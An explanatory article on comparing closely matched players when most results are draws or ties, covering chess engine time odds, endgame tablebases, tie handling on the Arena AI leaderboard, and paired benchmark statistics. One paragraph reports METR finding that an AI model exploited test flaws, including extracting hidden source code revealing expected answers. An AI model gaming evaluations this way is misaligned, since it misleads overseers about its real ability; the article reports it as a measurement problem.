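Draws don't change the unit, but they make the measurement less precise. The error in the ratio is roughly the standard error of the score divided by the change in score from one doubling of time. Draws reduce both, but they reduce the change in score more. To find the balance point at 10+0.1 to within 10%, a tester would need about 1,900 games with unbalanced openings or 4,200 with ordinary ones, even if all the games were played close to that point. If nearly every game ended in a draw at every ratio, no practical number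 of games would be enough.

The time ratio that makes the two engines even also depends on the openings. With six times as much time as its opponent, Stockfish 14 was ahead from ordinary openings and behind from unbalanced ones, both by margins far too large to be luck. Still, the even-match time ratios for the two kinds of opening differ by less than a quarter, while the Elo gaps at equal time differ by half.

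The project pairs the time ratio with a measure it calls normalised game pair Elo:

100 × log10( (2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½) )

Tied pairs drop out of this formula, and the developers describe the result as nearly independent of the opening book. This is fair at 60+0.6, where the two books give 205 and 221 at equal time, and 68 and 69 when Stockfish 14 has six times as long. It is less accurate at 10+0.1, where the books give 155 and 185 at equal time, and results with opposite signs when Stockfish 14 has the sixfold time advantage.

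### Six times or sixteen

The developers estimate the equivalent time odds at 60+0.6 as 16. This is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 was still ahead at the largest handicap they tried, which was eight times. Extending the trend in normalised game pair Elo gives about 16 with ordinary openings and 17 with unbalanced ones.

The time ratio grew because extra time helps an engine less when it already has plenty. With unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead at equal time was almost the same at both time controls. Giving Stockfish 14 four times as long cut that lead by 124 points in the fast games but only 76 in the slow ones. A larger time ratio can therefore mean that the newer engine's lead has grown, that extra time has become less useful to the older one, or both.

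The time ratio needed to level a match also depends on which engine's time changes. If both engines start at 60+0.6, a tester can make the match roughly level by cutting Stockfish 17's time to a sixth or by multiplying Stockfish 14's by about 16. A claim that one engine is "six times faster" is therefore incomplete without the actual times.

Testers can measure hardware in the same way. Stockfish's developers let a copy running on 64 processor threads search more and more positions until it played as well as a copy on one thread. It needed about twice as many positions, so spreading the search over 64 threads wasted about half the work. The waste was smaller with larger search budgets.

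Search depth is a poor substitute for time in these comparisons. To reach a depth of 49 half-moves from the starting position, Stockfish 10 searches about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. Much of that difference comes from newer versions skipping more moves, so the same depth doesn't mean the same quality of analysis.

In an older form of handicap, the stronger player starts without a pawn or a piece. This material handicap is hard to convert into rating points. According to notes from the University at Buffalo, the curve that relates material advantage to expected score has a different slope at different levels of play, so a pawn has no fixed value in Elo. Material also comes in large steps, while a tester can adjust time as finely as necessary.

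### What is twice the time worth?

In October 2021, the engine-testing site rebel13.nl matched Stockfish 14 against itself with unequal time, and did the same with Dragon 2.5, the engine also known as KomodoDragon. The games began from balanced openings, and the shortest setting was an average of one second a move. These are the results for the copy with twice as long:

| Seconds a move | Stockfish score | Stockfish draws | Elo gain | Dragon score | Dragon draws | Elo gain |
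|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 55.4% | 84.1% | 38 | 57.4% | 75.8% | 52 |
| 4 against 2 | 55.1% | 83.4% | 35 | 56.2% | 80.0% | 43 |
| 8 against 4 | 52.2% | 88.4% | 15 | 55.1% | 81.0% | 35 |
| 16 against 8 | 53.4% | 89.2% | 24 | 53.4% | 91.9% | 24 |

Against the one-second copy, Stockfish scored 59.9% with four times as much time, 62.5% with eight times and 66.8% with 16 times. Dragon scored 64.1%, 70.7% and 74.4% at the same multiples.

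The 16-second copy of Stockfish played only 1,000 games against four opponents, so its gain of 24 points has a standard error of about 7. The apparent recovery after the gain of 15 could easily be luck. The overall decline is more certain, because the site also tested nine other engines, with ratings from about 2,600 to 3,600, and for all 11 the doubling from 8 to 16 seconds added less Elo than the doubling from 1 to 2.

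Much of the apparent fall in returns to thinking time is due to the effect of draws on Elo. Measured in Elo, weaker engines gained more from extra time. Fruit 2.1 gained 121 points from the first doubling, while Stockfish 14, rated about 1,000 points higher, gained only 38. But the Stockfish copy with more time won 5.2 games for every one it lost, compared with 3.6 for Fruit. Stockfish's match had too few decisive games to show that it gained more than Fruit, but there is no sign that it gained less.

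The Elo gained from extra time also varies between versions of one engine. Stockfish's developers entered each version from 7 to 15 twice in a tournament at 5+0.05, once with 20% more time. With unbalanced openings, the extra time added 38 Elo for version 7, 41 for version 11 and 25 for version 15, with margins of error of about 4 to 7. Because of differences like these, no standard rate converts Elo into time.

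### Results against a third engine

If two engines draw nearly all their games with each other, a tester can see how each does against a weaker one. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) derives the usual formula for combining the results. If the first player beats the common opponent with probability x and the second with probability y, the first should beat the second with probability p, where

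p / (1 − p) = x(1 − y) / ( y(1 − x) )

With scores in place of probabilities, this is the same as subtracting one Elo gap from the other.

We can test the formula on matches between copies of one engine by comparing the direct result between the 16-second and 8-second copies with their results against each slower copy.

| Method | Gap for Stockfish 14 | Gap for Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 24 | 24 |
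| Both against the 4-second copy | 17 | 48 |
| Both against the 2-second copy | 35 | 24 |
| Both against the 1-second copy | 33 | 32 |

The indirect figures are consistent with the direct ones, given the small number of games, but they are less precise because each combines the errors of two matches. For Stockfish, the margin of error is about 14 points in the direct match and around 20 in the indirect comparisons.

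These are favourable conditions, since all the players are the same program. Suppose instead that engines A and B are unrelated and draw every game they play against each other. Against engine C, A scores 70% and B scores 60%. The formula puts A 77 Elo ahead of B and predicts that A will score 61% against B, but A actually scores 50%.

Both results are correct. A may choose complicated positions in which C makes mistakes but B does not, while B may choose safe positions that C can hold. A tester who cares about points won in a mixed tournament should prefer A. But that doesn't make A's moves any better against an opponent that avoids C's mistakes, and another weak engine with different weaknesses might lose more often to B than to A.

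Go provides an extreme case. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which fails to detect when its stones are being surrounded in a certain way. A program trained to use this attack could have excellent results against KataGo, but those results would be very little evidence of how it plays against anyone else.

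How much an engine gains from extra time can depend on its opponents. When Dragon and Stockfish each played against themselves, Dragon gained more Elo from extra time than Stockfish did, and rebel13.nl concluded that Dragon "scales a lot better". But the site also played both engines at one second a move against three other engines that had three seconds. Stockfish was rated 3,565 and Dragon 3,552, compared with about 3,700 and 3,650 on the GRL rating list, where all engines get three seconds. With a third of the time, Stockfish therefore lost about 135 points and Dragon about 100, the opposite of the order in self-play. This is only weak evidence that Stockfish depends more on time, because the list ratings are rounded and the list's openings were probably less balanced, given its much lower draw rates. But it is a good reason not to add gains from self-play to a rating earned against other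 engines.

A tester can reduce the problem by using many unrelated opponents and reporting each result separately. If A does better than B against nearly all of them, a peculiar weakness in one opponent is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Judging the moves

A drawn game contains dozens of moves, and some of them may be mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. Like Regan in his estimates of a rating for perfect play, a tester can use a reference engine to measure the average loss per move:

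average loss = sum of (value of best move − value of move played) / number of moves

Chess players usually express this in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared this measure with human ratings. They collected tournament games between players who were both rated close to a round number, such as 2,400, with at least 5,000 moves at each level. They used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 legal moves in every position to a depth of 13. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

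They also reduced the weight of errors in lopsided positions, because players of every level lost more value there. An error that turns a level position into a one-pawn disadvantage counts as 0.69, while one that reduces a three-pawn advantage to two counts as 0.29. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009:

| Rating | Moves that matched Rybka's first choice | Average scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
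| 2,700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2,400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2,000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1,600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The trend is strong, although players rated 1,800 did slightly better than those rated 1,900. The measure also allows comparisons between players who never met. Players rated 2,500 had an average loss of 0.068 in the late 1970s, 0.069 in the early 1990s and 0.071 in the late 2000s, so Regan and Haworth concluded there had been little or no rating inflation.

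Average loss can fit human players well and still rank two engines incorrectly. H. G. Muller gives the example of one player who rarely blunders and another who constantly makes tiny errors. If a piece is worth three pawns, the first player's average loss is about 33 times smaller, yet that player loses a match against the second from safe positions. The average treats many harmless errors as equivalent to one fatal error, although only the fatal error affects the result.

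Counting how often a player chooses the engine's move has a different weakness, because a player who has seen more than the engine may choose another move. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, compared professional players with an engine limited to roughly human strength, and used a much stronger engine to judge both. When the players moved quickly, they departed from the limited engine's choices more often, but their moves tended to be better.

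### When no stronger judge exists

Regan and Haworth wanted a judge so far above the players that it was "relatively omniscient". They estimated that their judge, Rybka at depth 13, played at a level of about 2,650 to 2,700, no better than the strongest players in their sample. The problem is much worse for top engines. An engine that judges its own moves with the same settings will find no mistakes, because it prefers the moves it played. If the judge is another engine of similar strength, the average loss measures how much the two disagree, and an engine that resembles the judge will look better than it is.

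Giving the judge much more time than the players had is a partial solution. But Stockfish 14 scored only 66.8% against itself when it had 16 times as much time as its opponent, a lead of about 120 Elo. Such a judge will catch some errors, but it uses the same neural network as the player and may share its blind spots.

It is hard to measure how far the best engine is from perfect play because we need to know the perfect moves, and the best engine is our main source of information about them. Strittmatter and colleagues note that in the large majority of positions, even the strongest engines can't determine the best move. Haque and colleagues likewise concluded in their 2024 talk that nobody can estimate an engine's distance from perfect play in general, but that exact answers are available for some endgames.

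### Checking moves against solved endgames

An endgame tablebase gives the result of every position with a certain number of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. As Lichess explains, programs build these tables backwards from checkmate and other known wins. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. A move counts as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. This definition doesn't depend on a judge, and it excludes inaccuracies that don't affect the result.

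Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on the three- and four-piece endgames that are not trivial. They used an early and a fully trained version of its neural network, each with and without a short search of 400 simulations per move. Their results for 20.6 million four-piece positions add up as follows:

| Network | Search | Mistakes | Share of positions |
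|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Early | 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.8% |
| Fully trained | None | 47,581 | 0.2% |
| Fully trained | 400 simulations | 714 | 0.003% |

With search, even the early network made no mistakes in two of the three endgames with three pieces, and the trained network made none in any of them. A test with exact answers can therefore also become too easy. To tell two strong engines apart, the tester has to find harder positions or allow far less search than the engines normally use.

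*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines' choices without search in 17 endgames of three to five pieces. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. But which engine made fewer mistakes depended on the endgame. Stockfish made mistakes seven times as often as Leela in won positions with king and rook against king and rook, while Leela made them more than four times as often as Stockfish with king, queen and rook against king and pawn.

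An overall error rate therefore depends on how many positions of each type the tester includes. These positions came from a list of all legal arrangements, and many would rarely occur in games. The experiment also set both engines to a rating of 2,850, far below their full strength. When the engines searched up to 400 positions in four of the endgames, both made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them narrowed.

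Go has no comparable tablebases, but mathematicians can solve some endgames exactly by dividing the board into independent regions. The 2024 talk describes a test on 120 such positions, all of them wins for White by half a point. The exact solver won all 120 as White against KataGo, which searched 100 positions a move. When they swapped colours, KataGo won 109 and lost 11. On some of the harder problems, KataGo still chose losing moves after searching more than 100,000 positions.

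In chess, exact checking covers a part of the game that now has little influence on results. Stockfish's developers measured how much each version gained from complete six-piece tablebases at a time control of 10+0.1. Stockfish 11 gained 15.8 Elo, but Stockfish 15 gained only 2.7 ± 1.4. Most of the mistakes that still decide games between top engines must happen earlier, with more pieces on the board.

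Larger tablebases will take a long time to reach those positions. The seven-piece set exceeds 18 terabytes, and each additional piece has multiplied the size by over 100, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Lichess offers a partial eight-piece set. A developer posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* has written a program to generate the rest, but does not expect the complete set before the end of 2030.

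## How do ties affect AI leaderboards built on people's votes?

Unlike a chess game, a comparison of two essays or travel plans has no rules that settle the result, so the best-known leaderboard for AI models, Arena, relies on people's votes. Visitors to its website send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or for a tie.

About a quarter of the votes on today's leading models are ties. Counting each tie as half a win, instead of leaving ties out, makes the gaps between models roughly 20–30% smaller. Neither method can show whether a tie means that the two answers were equally good or that the voter couldn't tell which was better.

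### From a vote to a rating

The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. The company Arena Intelligence now runs it. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the site reveals the models' names after each vote and picks new models for the next prompt. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

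Voters can also choose "both bad", which the company then called LMArena described as finding neither answer up to standard. An ordinary tie may mean that both answers were good. Neither vote favours one model over the other, so a rating built only from comparisons can't distinguish the two kinds of vote.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, with ties split evenly between the two sides. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the open-source program behind the leaderboards, describes an extension that adjusts for the style of the answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give the general form of such adjustments. With a single feature, it is

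P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j + v(x_i − x_j))))

Here u is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, x measures a feature of its answer, such as length, and v measures how much voters favour that feature. If voters tend to prefer long answers, a tie between a long answer and a short one counts slightly in favour of the model that wrote the short one.

On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points above Gemini 4 Argon, and the model in 15th place had 1,493. If a quarter of votes are ties, Carbon wins about 39 of every 100 votes against Argon and loses 37. Even against the model in 15th place, its expected score is 55%.

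Arena would need about 15,000 votes on direct contests between the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap. Four days earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes across all its opponents.

Arena publishes a "rank spread" for every model, which is the range of places that its confidence interval allows. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. On 18 November, both leading Gemini models had a spread of 1 to 3.

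Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but their ratings can still differ significantly. Gemini 4 Argon was rated 1,522 ± 5 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1,511 ± 6, and their rank spreads overlapped. If the errors are independent, the 11-point gap between them has a margin of error of only about 8 points, so it is statistically significant.

### Leaving out the ties

Suppose voters prefer model A in 42 contests, prefer model B in 28, and call 30 a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 57% and leads by 49 Elo points. If ties are excluded, A wins 60% of the remaining votes and leads by 70 points.

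Arena publishes ratings calculated with and without ties, so we can see how ties affect ratings based on real votes. The next table compares Arena's 18 November leaderboard with the version without ties.

| Model | Rating with ties | Points behind leader | Rating without ties | Points behind leader | Votes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,526 | – | 1,550 | – | 23% |
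| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | 23 | 1,522 | 28 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,445 | 81 | 1,445 | 105 | 27% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1,346 | 180 | 1,305 | 245 | 34% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1,288 | 238 | 1,202 | 348 | 31% |

Counting each tie as half a win shrinks a small gap between two models by about the share of votes that are ties. Large gaps shrink in the same way because they are mostly sums of small ones. For example, GPT-4 and Gemini 4 Carbon came out more than three years apart, so the calculation has to connect them through many models in between.

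The wider gaps don't separate the leading models any better. Without ties, the margin of error for Gemini 4 Carbon rises from 10 points to 13, and its rank spread is still 1 to 3. The first eight models stay in the same order.

The last column shows the opposite of the trend in chess, where stronger players draw more. Voters called about a third of GPT-4o's contests a tie, but only about a quarter of those involving the newest models. Most of an old model's votes were probably cast when it was new, so ties seem to have become less common as the models improved. If Arena's filter also removes "both bad" votes, one reason may be that two models now fail on the same prompt less often. Changes in the prompts or voters could also explain the decline.

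### One tie parameter for 427 models

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models assume that all equally matched pairs have the same tie rate. On Arena, a single rate would be too low for the AI models of 2024 or too high for those of late 2026.

Fang and colleagues describe the standard Bradley–Terry model as a baseline for ranking AI models and say that extensions can improve on it by using richer outcomes and information about the context. One such extension gives each pair of AI models its own threshold in Rao and Kupper's model, so the lead in performance needed to win a vote can differ between pairs.

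Suppose we set the threshold using the match with 42 wins, 28 losses and 30 ties. Two other AI models write very similar answers, and their match ends with 24 wins, 16 losses and 60 ties. With the same threshold, the extra ties count as evidence that the second pair is closer in strength, and the estimated gap is 25 points. If the second pair has its own threshold, that threshold accounts for most of the extra ties, and the estimated gap is 44 points.

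A leaderboard of 427 models has 90,951 pairs, and many of them have too few votes to estimate a separate threshold for each pair. The thresholds can instead be built from a few numbers per model. In the simplest version, each model has one number, and a pair's threshold is the sum of its two models' numbers. This allows some models to tie more often than others. With several numbers per model, the thresholds can also account for two particular models tying unusually often with each other, for example because they come from the same company.

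### Do ratings predict votes better without ties?

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether ties help to predict later votes. They used three public datasets from the site:

- LMArena, with 106,000 contests between 55 text models.
- SearchArena, with 24,000 contests between 13 models that search the web.
- VisionArena, with 30,000 contests between 17 models that can interpret images.

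Ties made up roughly 30–40% of each dataset. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie when the two models' expected chances of winning were within a set cutoff of each other. They chose the cutoff using the first 5% of votes and tested the predictions on the rest.

The test used Elo and three other rating systems. Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain and volatile each rating is. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for matching players on Xbox Live, represents each rating as a bell curve and has a built-in margin for draws. The fourth system was a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every vote.

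They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after a tie. The predictions still had to cover ties, so a system couldn't improve its score by avoiding the difficult cases. These are the shares of results that each system predicted correctly on two of the datasets, with the average relative change across all three in the last column:

| Rating system | SearchArena, with tie updates | Without | VisionArena, with tie updates | Without | Average change |
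|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% | +3.0% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% | +0.7% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% | +1.1% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% | +0.5% |

Ignoring ties when updating ratings helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from fewer updates. The systems that ignored ties also did better at every setting of the tie margin, so ignoring ties didn't make them worse at predicting ties.

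The gains are consistent but small, mostly under one percentage point on these two datasets. None of the systems predicted votes very well. A system that always predicted a tie would have been right 30–40% of the time.

To find out what causes ties, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 LMArena prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of contests usually end in a tie, a 37% increase would bring that to about 48%. Any model can answer a very easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question are often the same.

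By contrast, the difference between the two models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a tie. Ties were slightly less common, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate, only in the tenth of contests with the largest rating differences. The researchers concluded that ties mostly indicate that a prompt is easy or objective, and they recommended that rating systems take the prompt into account.

### The case for keeping ties

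Standard tie models predict the weak link between ties and rating gaps, so it is less damaging than it seems. If equal AI models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's formula gives 34% for models 100 points apart and 32% for models 200 points apart. Ties at 200 points are therefore about 0.9 times as common as between equals, close to what the study found for the most unequal contests. A single tie is weak evidence that two AI models are equal, but a statistical model can still be used to extract information from thousands of ties.

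The study also compared only the standard update for a tie with no update at all. It didn't test Davidson's model or Rao and Kupper's. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with its own margin for ties, gained the least from ignoring them. Part of the problem may therefore be how the other systems handle ties, though the researchers suggest that Elo's large gain could also arise because it doesn't measure uncertainty.

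The Bradley–Terry version gives ties particularly heavy weight. For each tie, it makes one update for a win and another for a loss. If a model's expected chance of winning is E and the step size is η, the two updates add up to

η(1 − E) + η(0 − E) = 2η(½ − E)

This is twice the update for half a win, so removing it doesn't test the ordinary half-win rule.

Random pairing is another reason to keep ties. If Arena chooses models without regard to the prompt, every pair gets a similar mix of easy and hard prompts over the same period. So if one pair ties on 60% of prompts while other pairs tie on 30%, easier prompts can't explain the difference. The two models must have something in common, which may be their quality, style or mistakes.

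Ties also matter to anyone choosing a model, because the win–loss ratio alone doesn't show how often a cheaper model's answer is at least as good. On the leaderboard of 22 November, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was 46 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about one cent per task, compared with five for Gemini. With a tie rate of 25%, voters would prefer MiMo's answer 31% of the time and Gemini's 44%, so they would find MiMo's answer at least as good on 56% of prompts.

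A leaderboard should count ties if it is meant to predict how often users will be more satisfied with one model than another. Decisive votes alone measure more directly which model is better when voters see a difference. A leaderboard can publish the shares of wins, losses and ties so that readers can calculate both measures.

A score of 50% can hide strong disagreement among voters. If half of them always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the rating gap is zero, just as it would be if everyone called every contest a tie. Fang and colleagues discuss models that give A and B separate strengths for different groups of voters, though these models are hard to estimate.

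### Differences that voters don't see

On Arena, a model's mistake counts against it only if the voter notices, whereas a chess engine can lose because of a fatal mistake that no spectator notices. The site describes its voters as a mixture of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Many of them will ask questions because they don't know the answers. As models become more expert than the people judging them, more of the remaining differences between models may be invisible to voters.

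Suppose A's answer is better on 45% of prompts, B's is better on 15%, and the two are equally good on the other 40%. The next table shows what happens if voters miss half of the real differences.

| What voters do | A wins | Ties | B wins | Elo gap | Win–loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice every difference | 45% | 40% | 15% | 108 | 3.0 |
| Miss half and vote for a tie | 22.5% | 70% | 7.5% | 53 | 3.0 |
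| Miss half and guess | 37.5% | 40% | 22.5% | 53 | 1.7 |

If voters admit that they can't tell, leaving out the ties recovers the correct ratio. If they guess, the ratio is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the tie rate, which is the same as for perfect voters. A fall in ties can therefore mean that voters have become better at telling answers apart or more willing to guess.

Voters may also notice some kinds of difference more easily than others. For example, A might avoid a subtle error that B makes on 30% of prompts, while B writes more attractively on another 20%. If voters notice a third of the errors and all the attractive writing, B wins twice as many votes as A. If we care more about the errors, more votes would only make us more certain of the wrong order.

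Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wu and Aji, which found that a single Elo score gives too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' own data, ties were least likely on the prompts rated most subjective, where no expert could correct the voters. This may be because people react more strongly to creative writing.

This evidence doesn't show how many ties on Arena hide a real difference in quality. Researchers could measure that by asking specialists to judge a random sample of tied contests in their own field. If the specialists clearly preferred one model's answers, the original voters would have missed a real difference. If the specialists were divided or also voted for a tie, it would be more likely that the answers were equally good.

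### Do hard prompts separate the models?

Chess testers reduce draws by choosing difficult starting positions, and Arena's separate ranking for hard prompts offers a similar option. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the project first selected these prompts. The AI model Llama-3-70B-Instruct checked over a million prompts against a list of criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. Each prompt's hardness score was the number of criteria it met, and about 20% scored six or more. People's votes still determined the ratings.

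Hard prompts now account for a much larger share of the votes. On 22 November 2026, the hard-prompt leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 4,463,398 votes, or 48% of the total. Either users now ask more demanding questions or Arena has changed how it labels prompts.

The harder prompts don't separate the two leaders. Gemini 4 Carbon led by only two points on them, compared with seven on the full leaderboard. Using only a subset of prompts also leaves fewer votes. On Arena's leaderboard for hard prompts in English, the first-place model had 1,022 votes, a margin of error of 19 points and a rank spread of 1 to 13.

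Filtering out easy prompts shouldn't reduce ties much. In the 2025 study, only the easiest prompts produced significantly more ties, and prompts of difficulty 5 did not differ clearly from those of difficulty 1. If a tenth of prompts are very easy and tie 48% of the time, while the rest tie 35% of the time, removing the easy ones lowers the tie rate from 36.3% to 35%.

A difficult prompt gives the stronger model more chances to show its ability, but the voter also needs more knowledge to recognise the better answer. An unbalanced chess opening doesn't have this drawback because the result still follows from the rules of chess.

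### Testing ten variants and publishing one

Model developers can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames. According to Arena, developers try many variants before a release, and the number varies by company. If a variant meets the company's standards and Arena's policy, its score goes on the public leaderboard under the model's official name.

Publishing only the highest-scoring variant inflates ratings, just as announcing only an engine's best test result does. The next table shows how many points this would add to the winner's rating, on average, if all the variants were equally good.

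| Variants tested | Each rating has a margin of ±10 | Each rating has a margin of ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |

If a developer tests ten variants, each with a margin of error of 10 points, luck alone adds about as much to the best variant's score as the seven-point gap between first and second place. A competitor that tests only one variant doesn't get this advantage. A 10-point margin is realistic for a new model, since Gemini 4 Carbon had one after 4,273 votes.

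The error shrinks as new votes arrive. If each of the ten variants got 4,000 votes before release and the chosen one gets another 12,000 afterwards, the expected error falls from eight points to two. Arena could remove this error by rating models only on votes cast after the company chose a variant.

But variants usually differ in real ways too. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will on average score about 17 points above the average variant. About four of those points are luck. The other 14 reflect answers that voters prefer, so new votes won't remove them. We can't tell from the votes whether those points come from better answers or from a style that appeals to Arena's voters.

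## How can two AI models be compared when both solve almost every task?

When two AI models both pass nearly every task in a benchmark, the most useful results for comparing them come from split tasks, the few that only one model solves. Each task is like a game of chess between the models. They tie if both pass or both fail, and one wins if it passes and the other fails.

### Five hundred tasks

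Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 475 | 10 |
| A fails | 5 | 10 |

Model A solves 97% of 500 tasks, and model B solves 96%. They tie on 485 tasks. Of the 15 tasks that only one model solves, A solves 10 and B solves 5. If we count each tie as half a win, A leads by 3.5 Elo, the same gap as in Stockfish's 10–9 win over Leela.

The exact paired test is the sign test applied to the tasks that only one model solved. Fifteen fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 10–5 about 30% of the time, so p = 0.30. A would have needed to win 12 of the 15 to reach the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for the ratio of A's wins to B's runs from 0.6 to 7.5, so B could be better, or A could be much better.

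As in chess, detecting a two-to-one ratio of wins with 80% power takes about 71 decisive results, which here are tasks that only one of the two models solves. If only 3% of tasks are decisive, the benchmark needs about 2,350 tasks.

### Wrong answer keys

Now suppose that the ten tasks both models were marked as failing have wrong answer keys, and that both models had answered them correctly. A's failures fall from 15 to 5 and B's from 20 to 10. B now fails twice as often as A, although their scores are only one percentage point apart. This difference matters to anyone who plans to let the model work unsupervised and has to fix its mistakes.

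Correcting these keys doesn't make us any more certain that A is better. The split is still 10–5 and p is still 0.30.

Answer-key errors on the split tasks matter much more. If three of B's five wins came from matching a wrong key while A gave the right answer, the true split is 13–2 and p is 0.007. If three of A's ten wins came from the same kind of error, the split is 7–8 and B is ahead. A tester who can't recheck all 500 keys should start with the 15 split tasks and the ten shared failures, without knowing which model gave which answer.

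Wrong answer keys also limit how high a score can go. If 2% of tasks are broken, a perfect model may pass only 98%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why it doesn't do the same for 99%. That measurement would need many more tasks, and the results would be much more sensitive to "potentially broken tasks".

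A model can also pass a task without solving it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated those attempts. If one model cheats more than another, some of the tasks that only one of them passes will reflect the difference in cheating instead of ability.

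### Paired errors and repeated runs

If a share s of the tasks is split, the gap between the two scores is g, and there are N tasks, the standard error of the gap is

√( (s − g²) / N )

In the example, s is 0.03 and g is 0.01, so the standard error is 0.77 percentage points and the 95% interval for A's lead is −0.5 to 2.5 points. Someone who knew only the two scores would have to treat them as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.16 points. Without pairing, the benchmark would need 2.3 times as many tasks for the same precision. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

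*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar comparison for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different without pairing, but 8 points are enough with it. Pairing the results and averaging several runs of each problem reduces the required difference to 2–4 points.

Repeated runs help because a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose A and B each solve the same 30 of the 500 tasks half the time and always get the same result on the rest. A single run would produce 15 split tasks on average, so the 10–5 result could easily come from two equal models. Ten runs of each task would reduce the standard error of the gap from 0.77 points to 0.24, and a real one-point lead on these tasks would be clear.

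More generally, with K runs of each task, the variance of the gap is

( variance between tasks + variance between runs / K ) / N

Adding tasks reduces both the error from the choice of questions and the error from variation between runs, but adding runs reduces only the second. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that the first was typically less than half the second. Variation between runs therefore accounted for at least 80% of the variance, and averaging ten runs would cut the standard error roughly in half.

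Repeating a task is less useful when a model always passes or always fails it. METR runs each task six times. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Results that look independent may also be related. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models on several paraphrases of each question. It calculates errors by resampling whole questions, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. The paper cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. If so, a reported margin of error of one point should be 1.7 to 2.5 points.

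A simple check, which the paper calls a null test, is to compare a model with itself. If two sets of runs from the same model produce about 15 split tasks, then 15 split tasks between A and B are not evidence that the models differ.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A raw score gives every task the same weight, however hard it is. Item response theory, a set of methods for analysing exams, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model from the same table of passes and failures. In the simplest version, the chance p that a model solves a task follows

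ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ability − difficulty

This is Elo's formula in different units, with the task as the model's opponent. If strong models fail a task, its estimated difficulty rises, and a model that solves it gets more credit.

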